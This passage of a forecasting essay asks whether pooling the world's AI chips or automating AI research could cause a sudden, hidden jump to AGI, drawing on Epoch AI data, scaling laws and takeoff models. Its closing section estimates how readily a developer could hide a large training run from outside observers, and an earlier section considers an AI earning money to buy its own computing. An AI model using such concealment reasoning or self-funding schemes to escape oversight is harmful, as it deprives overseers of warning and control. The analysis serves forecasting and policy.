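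Long contracts would slow the developer down, although a high enough offer would persuade some customers to sublet. The developer could also rent from many more sellers than someone training a model could, since the chips could be anywhere. The value of the work is a harder limit. Forty million copies working around the clock would supply as many hours as 168 million full-time employees, more than the full-time workforce of the United States. The price of remote work would fall long before the developer found customers for all the copies, and so would its bids for chips. Rivals might also build their own AGI within months, and a government might intervene.

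The first developer of AGI seems about 50% likely to double its share of the world's AI computing capacity within a year of finishing the model, and about 5% likely to control more than half of that capacity. Both estimates should rise if owners of reserved chips start to sublet them freely, and fall if several leading laboratories remain close in capability.

### Whether an AI could pay for its own computing

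An older idea is that an AI could take programming jobs on a freelance website and spend its wages on more computing. An AI can't sign contracts in its own name, so a person or company would have to hold the accounts and answer for the work. The economics are those of any small business. For each hour of running time, a copy makes

surplus = (share of time in paid work × price of the work) − running cost.

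If a copy costs $5 to run and its work pays $50, it breaks even when it has paid work 10% of the time. If it were always busy, its $45 surplus would pay to run nine more copies.

The margin is already wide on some tasks. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5 could do an hour of an engineer's debugging for $1 to $10. But that estimate covers only tasks the model completes. If clients accepted one job in five, the average income would drop to $10 to $20 per attempt, and someone would have to check the work. *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI's staff tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from their own jobs, and none met the standard they set for an employee.

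Competition would probably do more to limit the surplus. If it costs $5 to run an AI that does a job, anyone who rents the same model can offer to do the job for $6, and the price falls towards the running cost. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. An AI could keep earning human wages only if it could do work that other people's AIs couldn't.

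Finding enough customers to pay for many copies would also be difficult. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. To cover that at $50 an hour, its models would have had to sell about 200 million hours of labour in three months, the full-time work of about 385,000 people. A single copy might support itself, but paying for a large share of the world's chips would take a business the size of the largest companies, and customers, competitors and tax authorities would notice its sales.

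### Whether racing ahead avoids an overhang

Some people worried about AI have concluded that developers should build it as quickly as possible. They argue that if the smartest AIs always needed a large part of the world's computing, no single discovery could suddenly lead to thousands of fast copies, and society would have time to adapt. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this argument in 2023.

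Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the "hardware overhang" argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that took up much of the world's computing power might be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand faster AIs could soon follow. They see plenty of room for such gains in efficiency, because a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb. They also argue that even if progress stayed gradual, a quick succession of smarter AIs would not teach anyone how to make AIs care about what their designers want.

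They also point out that the hardware used for training can run copies once training ends. This is their strongest point because it doesn't depend on any assumption about thresholds. By Davidson's arithmetic, even a developer who trained on every chip it could get would finish with enough hardware to run hundreds of thousands of copies. Developers can't remove that overhang by racing as long as training takes so much more computing than running a copy.

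The racing argument is right that an overhang grows if software stands still while chips accumulate. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If companies kept buying at that rate, a two-year pause on software alone would end with about 11 times as much hardware available. A pause that also covered chips would avoid this. And companies buy the chips largely because AI keeps improving. Epoch AI notes that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in a year. Altman went on to build far more computing capacity, which Yudkowsky and Soares take as a sign that the argument was an excuse. The race he joined has produced most of the hardware that an AGI could now run on.

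## Testing whether pooled computing could cause a sudden jump

Premise 4 is that capability would jump once a developer passed a certain amount of computing. A developer could suddenly get far more computing, a model could become far more capable than the trend predicted, or a project could take outsiders by surprise. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025, but through cloud contracts that the press reported.

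### How much computing a pool would add

The largest possible gain would come from training one model on every AI chip in the world. If S is the computing in the pool, L is the computing at the largest single site and n is the number of sites in the pool, then

gain = (S ÷ L) ÷ 1.5^(log₈ n).

The divisor on the right is the loss from spreading training across sites, which is 1.5-fold for every eightfold increase in their number. Epoch AI put the world's computing stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and the largest site at 300,000, a ratio of about 52. Training across 50 sites would have reduced that by a factor of 2.1, leaving a gain of about 24-fold. The largest training runs were growing fivefold a year, so this gain would have equaled two years of ordinary growth. Pooling a tenth of the stock across 1,000 sites would have given only a 1.4-fold gain, or about two months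 of growth.

Both gains are smaller now. Epoch AI's latest estimate for Colossus 2 is 1.475 million H100-equivalents, up from about 1.16 million in early November. The world total is roughly 40 million, so the ratio of the world total to Colossus 2 has fallen to 27. Part of the fall is a correction, because the figure of 300,000 was already out of date in December 2025.

| Pool | H100-equivalents | Sites | Loss from splitting | Gain over the largest site | Ordinary growth it replaces |
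|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stock, December 2025 | 15.7 million | 50 | 2.1 | 24 | 24 months |
| A tenth of it | 1.57 million | 1,000 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 2 months |
| Whole stock, December 2026 | 40 million | 50 | 2.1 | 13 | 19 months |
| The 99 sites Epoch AI tracks | 18 million | 99 | 2.5 | 5 | 12 months |
| The five largest sites | 4.9 million | 5 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 6 to 7 months |
| A tenth of the 2026 stock | 4 million | 1,000 | 3.8 | 0.7 | None |

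The last row means that a tenth of the world's AI chips, spread over 1,000 sites, would now train a model more slowly than Colossus 2 does alone. Pooling the five largest sites would match a single site with 3.5 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, Meta plans to have 3.7 million at one site, Hyperion, by January 2028.

The calculation assumes sites of equal size, although no 50 sites hold the whole stock. It also extrapolates the loss from experiments with eight nodes, and assumes that the owners would agree to pool their chips, although five companies own 71% of them. It compares the pool with a run that uses the whole of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI warns that a data centre may be running many jobs at once. GPT-6 Astra used only about a quarter of the computing that Colossus 2 could do in 100 days, so a developer with sole use of that site could make a run about four times larger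 without pooling.

A pool would also need enough training data. In 100 days, at 30% of peak speed, the 50-site pool could do the equivalent of 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI has modelled a run of the same size, with 4 trillion parameters active at a time and 2,000 trillion tokens of text. That is more than 60 times the text that Meta used for Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew. Epoch AI expected much of the computing in such a run to go instead to generating artificial text and to reinforcement learning. The pool would also exceed a limit on efficient training. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limit for an efficient three-month run at 2 × 10^28 FLOP, less than half of what the pool could do.

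Full pooling matters only if AGI needs more computing than Colossus 2 could do in 100 days (3.8 × 10^27 FLOP) but no more than the pool could do. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of needing between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP and a 30% chance of needing more, with the 30% spread evenly over the next six powers of ten. The requirement then has about a 14% chance of falling in that range. Even then, the pool wouldn't bring AGI forward by much. If training runs grow fivefold a year and methods improve sixfold a year, developers would get the same effective gain without the pool in about nine months.

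### Whether more computing makes abilities appear suddenly

Developers can predict how well a language model will predict text before they train it. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to several hundred training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and L, the loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The 1.69 remains however large N and D become, because text can't be predicted perfectly. At 20 tokens per parameter, going from a full run on Colossus 2 to the 50-site pool lowers the loss from about 1.757 to 1.736. These exact values mean little because they extrapolate thousands of times beyond the models in the study, but loss in the formula falls smoothly as N and D grow, with no sudden jump.

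Skills can still appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. One reason is that the loss is an average, so if a skill affects one token in 10,000, a model can go from hopeless to perfect at it while L hardly changes. Another is that many tasks require several steps to all be right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes 20 steps with probability p^20. That is about 1% when p is 0.8, 12% when p is 0.9 and 82% when p is 0.99.

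Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

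Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they found in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods that gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they scored GPT-3 models' sums by the number of wrong digits instead of by whether the whole answer was right, the improvement became smooth. They also made image-recognition models appear to gain abilities suddenly by changing only the scoring.

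This was a good reason not to treat every sharp curve as a mystery. It matters less when the whole answer must be right, as in a bank transfer, where one wrong digit makes the result useless. Forecasters want to know whether they could predict such a change. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. In some cases they could then predict whether it would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing. A 13-fold jump is well beyond that range.

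In 2025, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues) reported that chance partly determines whether a model gains a capability. The researchers trained the same small model many times from different random starting points, and on some tasks most runs either clearly succeeded or clearly failed. Larger models succeeded more often, so the odds of success changed gradually with size, even though any single run seemed to show a sudden jump. A developer who can afford only one giant run might therefore see a real jump.

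*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calculates how a model's accuracy on each step affects the length of task it can finish. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing 693 steps. A small gain in accuracy can therefore make a model useful for tasks ten times longer. In the experiments, models also made more errors when their context included their own earlier errors, though models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this.

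The clearest recent break in the trend is the speed-up that began in April 2024. It came as developers turned to reinforcement learning, so it seems to have resulted from this new method rather than from reaching some number of FLOP.

AGI requires many skills, and if machines acquire them at different times, overall progress looks gradual. Progress could look sudden in a job that a machine can take over only when it has every skill the job needs, because by then it may be far better than people at most of them. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of self-driving cars, which might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough for the road. The paper counters that people usually work alongside a new technology before it replaces them. People already work alongside AI agents, so employers would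 probably notice most of the progress toward AGI.

### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts measures a technological jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. For instance, computer chess jumped by a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare on measures that people care about, and AI Impacts had verified only about five such jumps when it wrote the page. It left out cases where a measure starts from zero, since every invention has a first example.

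In 2020 the organisation published a broader survey of 37 trends, which found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was several times larger than any ship before it. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, and his backers simply decided to build on that scale, much as someone might decide to pool the world's chips. The ship lost money carrying passengers. The first nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but the survey found no clear jump in energy per dollar.

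The organisation chose trends in which it suspected jumps, so the survey can't give a base rate for technology in general. Ten large jumps in 37 trends, some of them thousands of years long, still suggest that a jump in any particular decade is unlikely.

AI Impacts also considered whether spare hardware could cause a jump, since a finished AGI could be copied onto many machines at once. It argued that all software is easy to copy, yet a new audio player spreads to millions of computers without causing a jump because it replaces one that was slightly worse. Similarly, an AI slightly weaker than AGI would already be running on the spare chips.

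This objection fails if a single discovery separates the two systems. The weaker AI would then lack what makes extra chips useful, so they would all still be available to the stronger one. But anyone making this argument has to say what the discovery is, and current AI is already taking up the spare hardware. The price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in 2026, and Epoch AI named Anthropic and OpenAI as the likely cause.

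Nuclear weapons have a threshold, the critical mass. In a smaller lump of uranium, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. Above the critical mass, each split atom causes more than one other to split, and the reaction grows until the lump blows apart. The scaling law has no such threshold, but AI research might have one if AI systems did the research themselves.

Without that feedback, there is about a 5% chance that a developer with several times more computing would go from a system clearly short of AGI to AGI within months. This estimate is a judgement, and it should rise if one of the very large runs planned for 2027 does much better than its developer predicted from smaller ones.

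### AI systems as AI researchers

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares how fast two kinds of research effort are growing. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold. Together these increase the number of AI researchers that companies could run by

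2.5 × 10 = 25 times a year.

Suppose AI systems do 1% as much research as people do today, and the amount they do grows 25-fold each year. They would match people in about 17 months and do 25 times as much a year after that. Total research would rise little in the first year and then enormously, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout. The paper predicts that the result will be a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

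Pooled computing is far better suited to running many AI researchers than to training one model, because the researchers can work on separate problems in separate buildings with little loss from splitting the computing. If a developer with 12% of the world's AI computing took over all of it, it could run eight times as many researchers. At 25-fold growth a year, the same increase would otherwise take about eight months.

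Whether the process speeds up or dies away depends on how hard the next improvement is. Tom Davidson has built several models of this. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20% of the world's intellectual tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years, with a 25% chance of less than one. He guessed that the second system would need about 10,000 times as much effective computing as the first. A 13-fold gain from pooling covers only about a quarter of that distance on a logarithmic scale.

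His later models concentrate on software and keep the number of chips fixed. They use a number r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If better software lets the same chips do proportionally more research, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Above r = 1 the doublings get faster and faster, much like a reaction above its critical mass, and below it they slow down. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden took 1.2 as their central value, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

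Suppose AI researchers have already cut the time for a doubling to one month. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take just over six months. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and the same gain takes about four and a half years. Davidson and Houlden also allowed r to fall as software approached its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that fully automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

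### Whether experiments would hold the researchers back

AI researchers would need computing for experiments as well. In Tadepalli's formula, labour (exponent 0.55) and experiments (0.45) can partly replace each other. A thousand times as many researchers with the same chips for experiments would make progress 45 times faster. But suppose researchers and experiments are harder to substitute:

rate of progress = 1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ labour + 0.45 ÷ computing for experiments).

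With both inputs starting at 1, a thousand times as many researchers now speed up progress only 2.2-fold, which is the most that any number of researchers could achieve. The two formulas give the same result for today, but their results differ by a factor of 20 for a future in which AI does the research.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used spending and staff data for four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily computing and labour can replace each other. When they measured computing by its total amount, the two replaced each other easily. When they allowed for experiments having to grow with the largest models, the two could hardly replace each other. Data from four companies over ten years are too limited to choose between these results.

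Other work gives some evidence for the bottleneck. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues found that the most important past improvements, such as the transformer, bring larger gains in larger models. Researchers who could run only small experiments might have underrated them. Tadepalli's 2026 analysis also traced much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to growth in its research computing. However, AI researchers could ease the bottleneck by designing better experiments, stopping failing ones early and finding bugs before using computing time on them.

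A pool would supply the computing for the missing experiments, since most of them are small enough to run at separate sites. Under either formula, a developer that doubled both its researchers and its computing for experiments would double its rate of progress. Pooling is therefore more useful to a company that already has AI systems capable of doing research than to one trying to build them.

### Yudkowsky and Thorstad on the returns to intelligence

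Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for large returns in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Human brains are only about three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same design, yet only people build cities. He saw no sign in this history that extra intelligence brought less and less benefit. He also pointed out that people kept improving computer chips exponentially while their own brains stayed the same. He argued that progress would have been much faster than exponential if the engineers' minds had sped up along with the chips.

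AI Impacts doubts the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution selected animals for surviving and reproducing, not for science, so a chimpanzee-sized brain designed for science might be only somewhat worse at it than a human brain. People may also owe much of their success to language, which lets them share discoveries. AI Impacts adds that feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast enough to dominate everything else.

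The philosopher David Thorstad disputed the idea of runaway growth in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that good ideas get harder to find because people find the easy ones first. He cited the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, who found that doubling the density of chips took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. He expected some slow part of the process to hold up the rest. He also argued that exponential growth in hardware had brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess.

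The chip example is weaker evidence for Thorstad than it looks. Research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, a little more than four doublings, while density doubled about 21 times. Ideas became much harder to find, but each doubling of effort still yielded about five doublings of density, which gives an r of about 5. If chips had been designing chips, progress could have sped up. Software may well have a lower r, and Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies more strongly to it, because the number of chips for experiments can't grow as fast as the number of ideas.

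Automated research seems about 40% likely to fit three years of AI progress into one at some point. This estimate is lower than Davidson and Houlden's because experiments look like a serious constraint. It should rise if a developer's software improves much faster for a year while its computing for experiments stays flat, and fall if companies use ever more AI researchers but progress still rises only in line with their supply of chips.

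An AGI might also invent better ways to use scattered hardware, making that hardware worth more to it than to present users. Eliminating the loss from splitting work across sites would raise the 50-site pool's gain from 13-fold to 27-fold. The AGI could exceed that only by getting more useful work out of the chips. More importantly, this route requires an AGI to exist already, so it could speed up events after the first AGI but can't explain how the first one arrives.

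### What outsiders could see beforehand

Even gradual progress would be a surprise if it happened in secret. Kryś and colleagues note that centralised training is easy to detect and controlled by a few companies. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reports concern that decentralised training could hide who has enough chips to train a frontier model. Observers can look for several signs of secret progress.

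| Sign | Pooling most of the world's stock | 39,000 rented H100s | A few hundred H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents | Sharp rises everywhere | Perhaps 4% to 16% higher | No change |
| Reservations | Many customers lose their service | The provider and its lenders know | An ordinary order |
| Power use | Unusual swings at many sites | About 33 megawatts | Under 1 megawatt |
| Network traffic | Heavy, regular exchanges between sites | Almost none from one site | Almost none |
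| Published runs | Hard to avoid | Only if the developer reports it | Below every legal threshold |

Rents are a poor warning sign because ordinary demand raised H100 rents by 38% up to March 2026, more than twice the rise that the 39,000-chip order would probably cause. Reservations are more informative, but mainly to the people who sign them.

Power use is easier to watch because large sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation as signs visible from above, and owners usually need an air-quality permit for the diesel generators. Epoch AI's analysts once found Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for one of Meta's. Its *AI data centers updates* is a dated public record that shows OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, growing from 764,000 to 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 1 November 2026.

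Epoch AI's revisions also indicate how large its errors can be. On the same day, it raised its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu from 76,000 to 97,000, and five days later it cut the estimate to 53,000. Epoch AI probably still tracks less than half of the world's AI computing, and it looks mainly for sites that will draw at least 100 megawatts. At Colossus 2's efficiency, a run of 10^26 FLOP on 39,000 H100-equivalents would need about 33 megawatts, so it could fit in a building that Epoch AI would not list. Amazon's standard buildings can also hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling equipment outside.

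Overhead images of a data center don't show who is using it or for what. A power company might learn more, because the thousands of chips training one model start and stop together, which makes power use swing. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts when it trained Llama 3, though a data center's owner can smooth them with batteries. Splitting a 10^26 FLOP training run between eight sites would send an average of about a gigabit per second from each site, which is unremarkable for a cloud customer. Encryption would hide the contents of this traffic, but its hourly pattern would still be visible.

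Public pooled runs are the easiest to follow, because their organisers have to recruit strangers and often record payments on an open ledger. A secretive developer would publish nothing and might ignore the reporting laws. A project like the one Steven Byrnes imagines, with a handful of chips and a new method, would give outsiders almost nothing to detect. The only warning might come from the people involved, or from seeing a small system learn new jobs unusually quickly.

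A well-funded developer seems about 50% likely to keep a 100-day run on 39,000 chips out of public view if it tries. That probability should fall if cloud companies have to report large training jobs, and rise as better methods reduce the number of chips needed.

Feedback from AI systems that do research would be hard to see for another reason. A leading company already has the chips, and it could give more of them to these systems by serving fewer customers, without putting up a new building or raising rents. Customers might notice slower service, tighter limits or a delayed release, but these also happen when a company is short of chips. Outsiders would learn much more from regular reports on how much of the company's research AI does and how fast its software is improving, but they would depend on the company to publish them.
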